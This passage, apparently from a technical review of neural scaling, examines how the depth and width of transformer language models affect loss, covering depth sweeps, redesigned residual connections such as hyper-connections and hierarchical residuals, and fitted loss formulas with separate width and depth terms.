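| Fahim and Karim, measured losses | 1 to 3 billion | N^0.24 | × 1.7 |
| Dey and colleagues | 50 million to 1.5 billion | N^0.20 | × 1.6 |
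| *How to scale your HEP ML models* | 10 to 100 million | Roughly constant | × 1 |

Ouyang and colleagues found 24 layers best at both of their sizes, but this is weak evidence that depth should stay constant. Their larger models have 2.2 times as many weights in their layers as the smaller ones, so the additive formula's cube-root rule would raise the best depth by 30 per cent. That could be an increase from 20 layers to 26, for example, and 24 is the tested depth closest to both.

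The loss also changes little with depth near its minimum, which makes the best depth hard to measure. In the 1-billion-parameter sweep by Fahim and Karim, doubling the depth from 24 layers to 48 changed the loss by only 0.018 nats. A small error in either loss could move the apparent best depth by several layers, and such errors also affect any exponent estimated from two or three of these minima.

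Differences in tuning probably explain much of the disagreement about how much excess depth hurts. Fahim and Karim used a peak learning rate of 0.0003 for every shape, and their published hyperparameter sweep covers only 16-layer models. At about 1 billion parameters, their 64-layer model did 0.076 nats worse than the best shape. Ouyang and colleagues found less than half that penalty in a smaller 64-layer model, although the penalty at a given depth should be larger in a smaller model. Under CompleteP, even the 179-layer model of Dey and colleagues lost only 0.044 nats, while Fahim and Karim's 80-layer model lost 0.157.

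The amount of training may matter too. At 1 billion parameters, the Gemstones models were trained on about 350 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 in the sweep by Ouyang and colleagues. If deep models learn more slowly at first, long training would favour them. The Gemstones checkpoints could be used to test this, because they include the same shapes at many points in training.

Comparing models with the same total number of parameters, embeddings included, favours deeper models, but the effect is fairly small at moderate sizes. In the 374-million-parameter sweep, the 64-layer model's extra layer weights lower its loss by about 0.01 nats under Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law. The effect is larger in smaller models with large vocabularies, where embeddings take a larger share of the parameters, and very small in the byte-level models, whose embeddings are tiny.

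Models with the same number of parameters but different shapes also use different amounts of computation. Narrow, deep models use more computation to compare tokens, especially in long passages, so they look better at equal parameters than at equal computation.

### Tasks on which depth may help more

Two models with the same loss can have different abilities. According to McLeish and colleagues, *Scale Efficiently* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) found that a model's shape strongly affected its performance on specific tasks after further training, but had little effect on its loss before that training.

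Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether depth helps models combine familiar words and structures in new ways. They trained models of several depths at each of three sizes (41 million, 134 million and 374 million parameters), then fine-tuned them on tasks that test this ability. Deeper models did better, and their lower language-modelling loss did not fully explain the difference. But the benefit of each further layer shrank quickly.

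To keep model size equal as they added layers in this experiment, Petty and colleagues shrank the hidden width inside the feed-forward networks. They kept the residual width, which is the length of the vector passed between layers, constant. Their results therefore show that some hidden width is worth giving up for depth on these tasks, but they don't show whether residual width is too.

*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) increases depth without adding weights by repeating the same layers. On addition and other artificial reasoning problems, a few layers applied many times did nearly as well as an equally deep model with different weights in every layer, and much better than the same few layers applied once. This fits the proofs that some function composition tasks need a certain number of sequential steps.

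Ordinary benchmarks give less sign that depth has a special benefit. McLeish and colleagues could predict average benchmark error fairly well from the loss alone, across all their model shapes. The points scattered more than in earlier work, which they attribute to the variety of widths and depths. If depth helped much beyond its effect on loss, a single formula should fit deep and wide models less well. But their larger models scored only 28 to 33 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives 25 per cent, so they were too weak for the results to show much about difficult reasoning.

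### Why a sweep at fixed size cannot prove an interaction

Along a sweep at fixed size, ℓm² is constant, so 1/m rises in proportion to √ℓ. Harm that seems to come from narrow layers could equally come from depth itself, or from too much depth for the width. The table shows three formulas that nearly agree on the result of Ouyang and colleagues at 374 million parameters. The first column of numbers gives the extra loss of a model with 64 layers of width 640 over one with 24 layers of width 1,024. The last two columns give the change in loss when a model grows from 24 layers to 64 without narrowing the layers.

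| Part of the loss that depends on shape | Deep, narrow model in the sweep | More layers at width 1,024 | More layers at width 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 210/m + 1.8/ℓ | +0.076 | −0.047 | −0.047 |
| 0.0419√ℓ + 1.8/ℓ | +0.083 | +0.083 | +0.083 |
| 2.965√(√ℓ/m) + 1.8/ℓ | +0.080 | +0.010 | −0.007 |

In the top row, extra layers help at both widths, and in the middle row they hurt equally at both. Neither row shows an interaction between depth and width. In the bottom row, extra layers hurt slightly at the smaller width and help at the larger one, as expected if depth needs width. The sweep alone is not enough to tell which of these accounts is correct.

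The sweep at 778 million parameters helps narrow the choice of formula. The 64-layer model's measured penalty was 0.035, but the middle formula again predicts 0.083 and the bottom one predicts 0.056. The top formula gives 0.035, but only because its constants were fitted to the two measured penalties. It also correctly predicts that 24 layers is the best of the five depths at both sizes, which is modest evidence in its favor.

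This still doesn't prove that depth and width don't interact. The top formula predicts a penalty of 0.010 for the 32-layer model at the smaller size, but the measured penalty was 0.020. It also predicts almost equal results for Fahim and Karim's two models near 7 billion parameters, but the deeper one did 0.12 nats worse. Poor tuning could explain that gap, but so could a real interaction. A different formula that includes an interaction and has freely chosen constants might fit both sweeps just as well. The comparison between sizes also assumes that the larger models' extra training data lowered the loss equally for every shape.

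Repeating layers adds depth without narrowing the model or adding weights. Ouyang and colleagues tested this at width 768. A standard model with 8 layers had a loss of 2.738. A model with 8 different blocks, four of which ran four times each for a total of 20 layer passes in sequence, had a loss of 2.680. A standard model with 20 different layers, and two and a half times as many weights in its layers, had a loss of 2.623. About half of the gain from increasing depth from 8 to 20 layers came without new weights, although the repeated blocks needed more computation. Testing for an interaction between depth and width would require repeating the comparison at another width and checking whether the extra passes lower the loss by a different amount.

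## Growing depth at fixed width and redesigning the residual connection

Deep, narrow transformers may do worse because their layers are narrow or because of the residual connection, and sweeps at fixed size can't separate these possibilities. In 2026 several teams tested the role of the residual connection by changing how layers pass information on, while leaving the attention and feed-forward computations largely unchanged.

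### Why later layers can add little

In a Pre-LN transformer, the running sum grows with depth while each block's addition stays about the same size. Suppose each step adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to the sum so far, and ignore the initial embedding. After 4 steps the sum has length 2, and the fifth step turns it by 27 degrees. After 64 steps it has length 8, and the next step turns it by only 7 degrees. Each block normalises the sum before using it, so only the change of direction affects the block's input. Late blocks therefore receive nearly the same input as their neighbours and have little effect on one another. *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) named the problem and traced it to the growth of the sum.

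Width doesn't appear in this calculation, so a wide Pre-LN network should be affected as much as a narrow one. If this dilution is the main reason deep models underperform, widening their layers is the wrong fix.

Wang and colleagues looked for signs of dilution in trained 32-layer models as part of DepthBench, their September 2026 benchmark. For pairs of layers in the last three quarters of each network, they skipped the earlier layer and measured how much the later layer's own update changed. In a separate test, they swapped the two layers and measured the change in loss. The table gives the share of pairs with a large effect in Pre-LN and two newer designs.

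| Test | Pre-LN | Hyper-connections | Attention residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping a layer changes a later update by more than 45% | 1% | 7% | 16% |
| Swapping two layers changes the loss by more than 15% | 8% | 35% | 46% |

Late Pre-LN layers are close to interchangeable, as the dilution account predicts. But the tests are only a rough guide to quality. Hyper-connections reach a lower loss than attention residuals despite scoring lower on both tests, and a model that breaks when two layers are swapped may be fragile. When Wang and colleagues removed single layers and checked accuracy on science questions, hyper-connections behaved much like Pre-LN, with only the first layer mattering a great deal.

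### Three redesigned connections

**Hyper-connections**, which *Hyper-Connections* introduced in 2025, replace the single running sum with several parallel ones, usually four. Each stream is a vector of length m, and together they form a matrix H with m rows and four columns. One attention or feed-forward step computes

H_k = H_{k−1}A_k + F_k(LN(H_{k−1}a_k)) b_kᵀ

The model first copies the token's embedding into all four streams. At each step, the four weights in a_k combine the streams into one vector of length m, which the block F_k processes as usual. The 4-by-4 matrix A_k mixes the old streams, and the four weights in b_k determine how much of the block's output goes into each stream. After the last layer, the model adds the streams together. Part of each weight is fixed after training and part depends on the token. The extra weights add only 0.3 million parameters to a model of 405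 million.

**Attention residuals**, from the team behind the Kimi models, replace the running sum with a weighted average, which each step takes as its input. The model stores the embedding and the output of every attention and feed-forward step separately. To set the weights, each step compares its learned query vector with a normalised copy of every stored vector and applies a softmax to the scores. A late layer can therefore use the output of layer 3 and ignore most of the others, whereas Pre-LN gives every earlier output a weight of 1. A block version saves memory by adding up the outputs within each of about eight groups of layers and storing only the group totals.

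**Hierarchical residuals** separate the length of the carried vector from the width at which layers compute. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Residuals*, divide the layers into a few consecutive blocks, four by default. Between blocks the model carries an outer vector of length 2m. A learned matrix R_b shrinks it to length m at the start of block b. The layers inside the block then run as an ordinary Pre-LN transformer of width m. At the end, another learned matrix W_b expands the result to length 2m, and the model adds it to the outer vector and normalises the sum:

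h_b = LN(h_{b−1} + W_b Φ_b(R_b h_{b−1}))

Here Φ_b stands for all the layers in the block. The large matrices appear only at the block boundaries, so making the blocks deeper doesn't add more of them.

### DepthBench at 400 million parameters

DepthBench compares ten designs at a nearly fixed total size. Besides Pre-LN, it includes four that change the normalisation, two versions each of hyper-connections and attention residuals, and one whose attention can also use keys and values from earlier layers. Wang and colleagues trained every model on 8 billion tokens. They tried several learning rates for each design and found that the same one was best at every shape, so a poorly tuned learning rate probably does not explain their results.

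| Design | 16 layers, width 1,216 | 32 layers, width 896 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-LN | 2.759 | 2.782 | +0.023 |
| Attention residuals | 2.751 | 2.718 | −0.033 |
| Hyper-connections | 2.729 | 2.699 | −0.030 |

The advantage of hyper-connections over Pre-LN grew from 0.030 nats at 16 layers to 0.083 at 32. Both new designs kept improving as depth increased to 70 layers of width 640, the deepest shape at this total size. Their deeper models also assigned higher probabilities to correct answers in science and mathematics and, less consistently, in programming.

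Some of the improvement comes from how the benchmark counts parameters. The 32-layer models have smaller embeddings and so 9 per cent more weights in their layers. Under Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, this would lower the loss by about 0.018 nats, more than half of either design's gain. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the sweep with about 300 million weights in the layers of every model. Both designs still improved with depth, although the deeper models now had fewer parameters in total. In the main sweep, Pre-LN got worse with depth despite its extra weights.

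The four designs that change only the normalisation help test the dilution account. One of them, LayerNorm Scaling, multiplies the normalised input of layer k by 1/√k to slow the growth of the running sum. None of the four benefited consistently from deeper, narrower shapes, so controlling the size of the sum was not enough to make up for the narrower layers.

The restricted versions of the two successful designs also lost most of the benefit. To make large models more stable, manifold-constrained hyper-connections require every row and column of the mixing matrix A_k to sum to one, with no negative entries. Repeated mixing of this kind makes the streams alike. If two streams each keep 90 per cent of their own content and take 10 per cent of the other's, the difference between them shrinks by 20 per cent at each step, leaving about 1 per cent after 20 steps. Wang and colleagues multiplied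 together all the mixing matrices in their trained models and measured the effective number of independent directions that remained. The original design kept 2.5 to 2.8 out of four, and the constrained one kept 1.4 to 1.7. The constrained design's loss was lowest at 24 layers.

Block attention residuals reached their lowest loss, 2.715, at 20 layers, and the loss rose to 2.730 at 32 layers. In the 32-layer model, the first eight layers gave almost no weight to the running total of their own group, so they kept taking the embedding as input instead of building on one another. This part of the network grows with depth because the number of groups stays at eight. The block version's loss at 20 layers is still slightly lower than the full version's at 32, so a design that gains more from depth isn't necessarily better at an ordinary depth.

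### Larger models and hardware cost

Wang and colleagues trained 1.6-billion-parameter models in three shapes, ranging from 28 layers of width 2,048 to 54 layers of width 1,504. Models with attention residuals still improved with depth, but those with hyper-connections showed no clear gain. At 500 million parameters, gradients had already exploded in the shallowest model with hyper-connections.

They didn't tune the learning rate at the largest size, and used 0.0005 for every design. González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues (2026), in *Depth Memory*, tuned it for 28-layer models of nearly the same size, trained on three times as much text. A rate of 0.001 was best for all four designs they tried, including Pre-LN and constrained hyper-connections, and using 0.0005 instead raised the loss by 0.006 to 0.009 nats. An error of that size could hide a small gain from depth. *Depth Memory* didn't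 test the original hyper-connections, which Wang and colleagues consider more sensitive to such settings.

Adding layers at a fixed parameter count also increases computing time and memory use. Reading a passage of 4,096 tokens takes about 3.0 trillion arithmetic operations with 16 layers and 4.4 trillion with 70, and the memory for the keys and values of earlier tokens more than doubles. These increases come from the model's shape, so they affect all the designs. By Wang and colleagues' formulas, attention residuals add only about 2 per cent more arithmetic at 70 layers, and hyper-connections about 1 per cent. But moving the extra vectors in and out of memory takes time, and hyper-connections used the most GPU time of the designs measured.

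Full attention residuals need the most memory. When González-Martínez and colleagues ran a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 64 prompts of about 2,000 tokens each, peak memory was 7.8 gibibytes with Pre-LN, 11.3 with block attention residuals and 34.8 with full attention residuals. This helps explain why developers would want the restricted versions, even though those versions gain less from depth.

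### From 8 to 128 layers at width 512

DepthBench narrows the layers as it adds more. Wang, Lu and colleagues instead fixed the layers' computing width at 512 and increased the depth from 8 to 128 layers, training every model on 30 billion tokens. As controls, they included hierarchical models whose outer vector has at most 512 dimensions. These have the extra matrices and normalisation but not the extra residual width.

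| Layers | Standard Pre-LN | 4 blocks, carried width 512 | 4 blocks, carried width 1,024 | 8 blocks, carried width 512 | 8 blocks, carried width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.473 | 3.440 | 3.420 | – | – |
| 16 | 3.322 | 3.286 | 3.264 | – | – |
| 32 | 3.179 | 3.141 | 3.129 | 3.142 | 3.118 |
| 64 | 3.056 | 3.020 | 3.002 | 3.023 | 2.999 |
| 128 | 2.977 | 2.939 | 2.911 | 2.915 | 2.902 |
| Gain from the last doubling | 0.079 | 0.081 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.097 |

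Successive doublings of depth lower the standard model's loss by 0.151, 0.143, 0.124 and 0.079 nats. On a graph with a logarithmic depth axis, the loss curve therefore bends away from a straight line at the last doubling. The additive loss formula produces such a bend at any width, so the bend alone doesn't show that the network is too deep for its width.

With four blocks, doubling the carried width reduces the bend, since the last doubling of depth gains 0.091 nats instead of 0.081. Raising the number of blocks from four to eight without widening reduces it further, and the last doubling then gains 0.108 nats, the most of the five columns.

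Dilution could explain the bend. A model of 128 layers makes 256 additions to its running sum, and in the simple calculation above the last one turns the sum by 3.6 degrees. Normalising at the end of each of eight blocks returns the sum to standard size after at most 32 additions, the last of which turns it by about 10 degrees. Poor tuning could also contribute to the bend. Wang, Lu and colleagues mention no separate tuning of the learning rate for the deeper models, and the experiments with CompleteP showed that a lack of such tuning can make depth look less useful than it is.

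The last four columns also give a two-by-two test of whether depth and residual width interact. With four blocks, widening the carried vector lowers the loss by 0.018 nats at 64 layers and 0.028 at 128, an interaction of about +0.01. With eight blocks, the gains are 0.025 and 0.014, an interaction of about −0.01. Each figure comes from single runs. The two runs by Ouyang and colleagues that differed only in random seed were 0.006 nats apart, so neither interaction can be distinguished from noise.

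At 8 layers, widening the carried vector adds 12 per cent to the weights outside the embeddings, which under Kaplan and colleagues' law would explain the whole gain. At 128 layers, it adds less than 1 per cent, far too little to explain a gain of 0.028. With the extra weights accounted for, the results from the four-block models suggest that a wide carried vector helps more in deep networks, but the eight-block models still show no such trend between 32 and 128 layers.

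### Separating normalisation from widening

Wang, Lu and colleagues added the parts of their design one at a time to a model with 12 layers of width 768.

| Model | Test loss | Further improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Pre-LN | 3.194 | |
| Normalise the running sum at four points | 3.171 | 0.023 |
| Add the outer vector and learned matrices, carried width 768 | 3.157 | 0.014 |
| Carried width 1,536 | 3.130 | 0.027 |
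| Carried width 2,304 | 3.124 | 0.006 |
| Carried width 3,072 | 3.125 | −0.001 |

Doubling the residual width accounts for less than half of the total improvement of 0.064 nats at that width. It still contributes, because a model with the doubled width but no normalisation at the boundaries beats the standard one by 0.039 nats. If the learned matrices are instead left at their random starting values, the loss rises from 3.130 to 3.161, so the extra width is of little use unless the network can learn what to store there.

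Tripling or quadrupling the carried width brings little improvement over doubling it. In two larger models, with 16 and 20 layers, the best of these wider versions improved on doubling by 0.011 or 0.012 nats. Wang, Lu and colleagues attribute most of these further gains to the additional weights.

Across five model sizes from 70 million to 626 million parameters, moving from equal to doubled residual width lowered the loss by 0.013 to 0.027 nats, with no clear trend as the networks became deeper and wider. The team also tested the full design on a 16-layer model with 6.9 billion parameters, of which 1.3 billion are active for each token. After 500 billion training tokens, its test loss was 0.018 nats below the standard model's. So the improvement persists in long training, though 16 layers are too few to learn much about very deep networks.

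### Other ways to carry more

Depth Memory keeps the ordinary running sum and adds a table of earlier outputs. Each attention or feed-forward step writes its output to the table under a short key, and later steps use a query to retrieve a combination of earlier outputs. The table stays the same size however many layers write to it. In the main version, it holds eight numbers for each entry of the running-sum vector. A least-squares rule updates the table so that each key recovers its stored output as accurately as possible.

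González-Martínez and colleagues compared designs with 24 layers of width 1,024, tuning the learning rate for each. The loss was 2.544 for Pre-LN, 2.504 for constrained hyper-connections and 2.491 for Depth Memory. A version of Depth Memory with half the table, which stores as many numbers as four streams, reached 2.497. How a model retrieves stored information therefore seems to matter as well as how much it can store, although Depth Memory also has its ordinary running sum. Without that sum, when layers could read only from the table, the model did worse than Pre-LN.

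On the DepthBench shapes, Depth Memory improved on Pre-LN at both sizes. At 400 million parameters it did best at moderate depths, and its loss rose at 70 layers, where hyper-connections did better. At 1.6 billion its loss fell steadily from 28 layers to 54. The reverse happened with hyper-connections. With only three shapes at the larger size and learning rates copied from DepthBench, these results are too limited to show that the preferred depth of either design generally changes with scale.

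In *Variable-Width Transformers*, Wu, Sieberling and colleagues (2026) vary the width at which layers compute. The layers narrow until three quarters of the way through the network, where they compute at 30 per cent of the standard model's width, and then widen again. To keep the number of parameters about the same, the team's width rule makes the first and last layers about twice as wide as the standard model's. A narrow layer works on part of the carried vector and leaves the rest unchanged for later layers to use.

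In models of 200 million to 2 billion parameters, this lowered the loss by 0.022 to 0.039 nats. At 500 million parameters, the loss was 3.138 for the standard model and 3.099 for the variable-width model. Replacing the unused entries with zeros instead of preserving them raised the variable-width model's loss to 3.124, so nearly two thirds of the gain depended on carrying information past the narrow layers. This design and hierarchical residuals both ended up with a carried vector about twice the usual length, though neither team set out to test the other's idea.

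Zhou and Bordelon (2026), in *Sliding Networks*, give a theoretical reason for widening the carried vector as depth grows. In a standard transformer, the ratio m/(ℓh) from Chizat's sampling error shrinks with depth, where m is the residual width, ℓ the depth and h the hidden width. As the ratio shrinks, random differences between the entries of the carried vector average out under scaling rules that keep each block learning. These differences count as error in Chizat's bound, but Zhou and Bordelon argue that they give the network a useful variety of features.

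They widen the carried vector faster than the hidden layers to keep the ratio constant. If a standard recipe multiplies depth, residual width and hidden width by 4, theirs multiplies them by 4, 8 and 2, which gives the blocks the same number of weights. On a small collection of Shakespeare's plays, their largest model reached a training loss of 0.368, compared with 0.392 for the standard shape. They then got an even better result with the standard shape by giving groups of hidden units correlated starting weights, so at least some of the wider vector's benefit can be had without making the vector wider than the standard shape's.

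These are training losses on a text small enough for models of about 800 million parameters to memorise, so they are poor evidence of how well the models would predict new text. The best depth also depended on the data. At a fixed parameter budget, a single very wide block fitted the Shakespeare text best, while on a large collection of web text 12 or 24 layers did much better than one. Zhou and Bordelon say they have no theory of when depth should beat width.

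### A thousand layers in reinforcement learning

Networks in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by acting, usually have only two to five layers. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (2025) trained residual networks of up to 1,024 layers to steer simulated robots towards goals without a hand-designed reward signal. Performance on its tasks rose 2-fold to 50-fold with depth, often in sudden jumps. For a humanoid robot, 8 layers of width 256 did better than 4 layers of width 2,048, although each of the wider layers had about 64 times as many weights.

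This is a counterexample to any general rule that deep networks must be wide, but it doesn't carry over easily to language models. The robots generate their own training data, so a slightly better network reaches new places and learns from better data, which can magnify its advantage. The starting networks may also have been too shallow to compute the number of steps the tasks require.

### Width in another form

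The layers of the 70-layer models in DepthBench compute at a narrow width of 640, but the new designs make much more information available to later layers. For attention residuals, the count in the table covers all the stored vectors that the last step can read.

| Design | Layers | Width at which layers compute | Numbers carried or stored per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-LN | 16 | 1,216 | 1,216 |
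| Pre-LN | 70 | 640 | 640 |
| Hyper-connections | 70 | 640 | 2,560 |
| Depth Memory | 70 | 640 | 5,760 |
| Attention residuals | 70 | 640 | 90,240 |

By this count, hyper-connections at 70 layers have about twice the residual width of the shallowest Pre-LN model. The results show that layers of width 640 can be enough when there are many of them, so narrow computation isn't what makes deep Pre-LN models of this size worse. But because the residual vector in the hyper-connection model isn't narrow, the results don't show that a deep network can perform well with a narrow one.

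Storage can't be the whole explanation either. Constrained hyper-connections also carry four streams but don't keep improving with depth, and Depth Memory carries more than hyper-connections but does worse at 70 layers. In the hierarchical models, normalising more often helped very deep networks as much as doubling the carried width. Most likely, deep Pre-LN models have two separate problems, a shortage of space in the carried vector and the dilution of late layers. The successful designs probably relieve both to different degrees.

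DepthBench can't isolate the effect of the carried vector's width, because every design in it narrows the carried vector and the layers together. Hierarchical residuals could isolate it by keeping the carried width at 1,216 while the layers went from 16 of width 1,216 to 70 of width 640. If the loss still rose with depth, that would point to dilution or the narrow layers, whereas a falling loss would point to the narrowing of the carried vector in DepthBench. Attention residuals are less suitable for this test because each added layer stores two more vectors, so the available space grows with depth.

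## Loss formulas with separate terms for width and depth

A formula fitted to hundreds of models covers many more shapes than experiments on particular designs, which compare only a handful. The leading candidate is the additive formula, a/m + b/ℓ + c, where m is width and ℓ is depth. In this formula, adding a layer from a given depth lowers the loss by the same amount at every width. Its supporters have a theory for each term and have fitted the formula to published losses, but little of this evidence tests whether the two terms are really separate.

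### Interference between features

A language model's vectors have m entries, but the model must represent far more than m things, including every token in its vocabulary and many more concepts. Researchers call each of these things a feature and picture it as a direction in the space of possible vectors. At most m directions can all be at right angles to one another. With more than m features, some must overlap, so reading one feature also picks up a little of those it overlaps with. Researchers call this crowding superposition.

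The overlap between two random unit vectors in m dimensions, measured by their dot product, averages zero, and its square averages 1/m. At width m = 1,000, a typical overlap is about 0.03. Choosing the vectors carefully can't reduce overlap much further, because in any set of many more than m vectors, some pair must overlap by at least about 1/√m. If the loss from interference is proportional to the squared overlap, it falls as 1/m.

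Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, tested this argument on a toy network without stacked layers. The network compresses a long list of features, most of them zero in any example, into m numbers, then tries to recover the list. They adjusted weight decay to control how many features it kept. When it kept only the m most common features, the loss came from the ones it ignored, so the loss depended on how quickly feature frequencies fell off. When it kept nearly all of them, the loss fell roughly as 1/m for a wide range of frequency patterns. This rule breaks down if a few features dominate. If the k-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/k^α, the loss falls faster than 1/m once α exceeds 1.5. For tokens in ordinary text, α is close to 1.

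They then examined four families of open language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The squared overlaps between rows of the output matrix, which converts the final vector into token scores, fell roughly as 1/m. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as m^(−0.91 ± 0.04).

That exponent doesn't isolate the effect of width, because the wider models in these families are usually deeper too, as Liu, Liu and Gore acknowledge. If depth grows nearly in proportion to width, an error caused by too few layers also falls roughly as 1/m. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) adds that measurements of the output matrix don't show what limits the loss in the rest of the network.

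### Averaging across similar layers

The argument for a 1/ℓ term is that many layers compute nearly the same thing, each with its own errors. If ℓ layers each estimate the same correction, with independent errors of variance v, their average has an error of variance v/ℓ. Near its minimum, the loss rises with the square of the error, so the loss these errors add falls as 1/ℓ.

Liu and colleagues looked for signs of this in Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same data. In the 24-layer model with 410 million parameters, they measured how far each layer turned each token's vector. The first and last layers turned it by nearly 90 degrees, and most of the layers in between turned it by about 26 degrees. This pattern held for 99.6 per cent of tokens. The vectors of the remaining tokens stopped changing early, and most of those the researchers checked belonged to the first tokens of documents.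 In deeper Pythia models, the average turn in the middle layers was smaller, roughly in proportion to 1/ℓ.

This is poor evidence for the textbook view that each new layer adds a higher level of abstraction. It fits averaging, but it also fits the idea that the layers follow a smooth path, which extra layers divide into finer steps. Successive steps along a smooth path should point in similar directions, but in Pythia they were only weakly related.

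To distinguish between the two accounts, Liu and colleagues trained small residual networks of 6 to 48 layers to imitate a fixed 128-layer one. All had width 32, so a lack of width could not cause the errors. The 128-layer network had either the same weights in every layer, which makes its path smooth, or separate random weights in each layer, which makes its path jagged.

The jagged version gave a loss close to 1/ℓ in every condition. The smooth version gave 1/ℓ³ after full training. Each of its ℓ steps has an error of order 1/ℓ². If these errors are independent, their sum is of order ℓ^(−3/2), and squaring it gives a loss of order 1/ℓ³. Replacing each block with a more accurate two-part step raised the smooth exponent from 3 to about 4 and left the jagged exponent at 1. The same change could be tried in a language model.

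The exponent alone can't distinguish averaging from smooth refinement in language models, because the smooth version also gave about 1/ℓ when training was incomplete. Training was slowest when the target probabilities were concentrated on a few outputs, as they often are for the next word in a text. The angles between successive steps should be small on a smooth path, but small angles didn't appear clearly in the toy networks either. Averaging is the better-supported explanation for Pythia, but unfinished smooth refinement remains possible.

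### Fitting both terms

For a direct test on losses, Liu and colleagues used results from Chinchilla, DeepMind's 2022 study of how to divide computation between model size and data. Other researchers had reconstructed the individual losses, and the fit used 203 of them after dropping the 40 highest. The formula had a free exponent for each term:

loss = a/m^p + b/ℓ^q + d/D^s + c

where D is the number of training tokens. The fit gave p = 0.98 ± 0.08, q = 1.2 ± 0.3 and s = 0.30 ± 0.01. Its average error was 0.4 per cent, and was no larger on points held out of the fit. At a loss of 2.5, that is 0.01 nats.

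The data determine the width exponent fairly well, but not the depth exponent. Depth in the Chinchilla models grows roughly as m^0.67, so only departures from this trend can separate the two terms, and the depth term is smaller. Refitting to random resamples of the same points gave a depth exponent of 1.01 ± 0.02, a range far too narrow to be consistent with the main fit's ± 0.3. The wider range is safer, since Liu and Gore later found 0.97 ± 0.20 for depth and 0.87 ± 0.06 for width using a slightly different selection of points.

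Liu and Gore then set both exponents to exactly 1, which gave a = 381 ± 8 and b = 2.98 ± 0.21. For a network with 24 layers of width 1,024, the width term is 0.37 nats and the depth term 0.12.

The a/m term covers every kind of width, because residual width and hidden width grow together in a standard model family, but the interference theory is about the length of the vectors. When Wang, Lu and colleagues doubled only the vector carried between blocks in a 12-layer model, from 768 to 1,536, the loss fell by 0.027 nats. Halving the entire a/m term would have lowered it by about 0.25 nats. The limited length of the carried vector therefore seems to account for only a small part of the fitted term, although interference could have remained inside the blocks, where the layers still read and wrote vectors of length 768.

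### The best shape and how much it matters

To find the best shape for N parameters, replace ℓ with N/(12m²). The part of the loss that depends on model size becomes

a/m + 12bm²/N

Its slope is zero when a/m² = 24bm/N. Since N = 12m²ℓ, the right-hand side equals 2b/(mℓ), and so

m/ℓ = a/(2b)

At the best aspect ratio, the width term is twice the depth term. The Chinchilla constants give a best ratio of 64.4 ± 5.8. Fitting the same formula to six Pythia models gives 37.2 ± 6.7, though six losses are very few for fitting three constants.

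Let r be a network's aspect ratio divided by the best one. At fixed N, width is proportional to r^(1/3) and depth to r^(−2/3), so the model-size loss is its minimum multiplied by

(2/3)r^(−1/3) + (1/3)r^(2/3)

| Aspect ratio, if 64 is best | r | Increase in model-size loss |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1/4 | 19% |
| 32 | 1/2 | 5.0% |
| 64 | 1 | 0 |
| 128 | 2 | 5.8% |
| 256 | 4 | 26% |

For a model with a billion parameters, the minimum is about 0.33 nats, so halving or doubling the best aspect ratio raises the loss by less than 0.02 nats.

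Liu and Gore report that ratios from about 20 to 180 raise the loss by less than 5 per cent, measured against all the loss that more parameters or data could remove. When computation is divided optimally between model size and data, half of that loss is model-size loss, so a 5 per cent rise in the total equals a 10 per cent rise in the model-size loss. With that limit, the formula gives a range of about 24 to 158. At 20 and 180, it gives an increase of nearly 7 per cent by their measure. The stated range is therefore a little too wide, but the conclusion that the minimum is flat still holds.

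These constants can be tested on the sweeps by Ouyang and colleagues, which were not used in the fit. With them, the formula correctly predicts that 24 layers is the best of the five depths at both sizes. But it predicts a penalty for 64 layers of 0.146 nats at the smaller size and 0.071 at the larger, about twice the measured penalties. The constants that suited those sweeps earlier, 210 and 1.8, are a little over half as large but imply nearly the same best ratio, 58. So the best ratio may carry over between training recipes better than the size of the penalty does.

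The best ratio of width to depth stays constant as models grow only if both exponents are equal. With width exponent p and depth exponent q, Sun and colleagues show that the best depth grows as N^(p/(2q + p)). If p is 0.98, this is N^0.35 when q is 0.9 and N^0.25 when q is 1.5, the two ends of q's error range. The Chinchilla fit is therefore too imprecise to show whether larger models should keep the same proportions or become relatively wider.

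An additive formula can even produce the logarithmic rule of Levine and colleagues. If the depth term is b·e^(−kℓ) instead of b/ℓ, the best shape satisfies

m = a·e^(kℓ)/(2bkℓ)

so width has to grow almost exponentially with depth. The gain from an added layer is still the same at every width. The rate at which the best depth grows is therefore no evidence, by itself, for or against an interaction.

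### A regression problem that theory can solve

Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025), in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, derive width and depth terms for a simplified transformer that has no softmax in its attention and no feed-forward networks. Each prompt contains example pairs of an input vector x and a number y, related by a hidden linear rule that changes from prompt to prompt. The model must infer the rule from the examples to predict y for a new x. After training, its ℓ layers act like ℓ steps of gradient descent on the examples.

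Whether depth helps depends on the inputs. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, one layer is enough when the prompt is very long, but more layers help when the prompt has a limited number of examples. When there are as many examples as input dimensions, the paper's general formula implies that one layer can remove only half the error, while unlimited depth removes all of it.

One layer is also enough for long prompts if the inputs vary more in some directions than in others and those directions never change, because training can then store the right correction for each direction in the weights. But the error rises when the directions change.

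Depth is essential when the directions change with every prompt, because the model can't store a correction in advance and has to approach the answer step by step. Each layer multiplies the remaining error in a direction by about 1 − λ, where λ is the variance in that direction divided by the largest variance. Directions with a small λ therefore need many more layers. After ten layers, about 35 per cent of the error remains where λ is 0.1, and about 90 per cent where λ is 0.01.

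Suppose the k-th strongest direction has variance proportional to k^(−ν). Then ℓ layers can learn about ℓ^(1/ν) directions, while a network of width m can represent about m. Neither limit wastes the other when

ℓ ∝ m^ν

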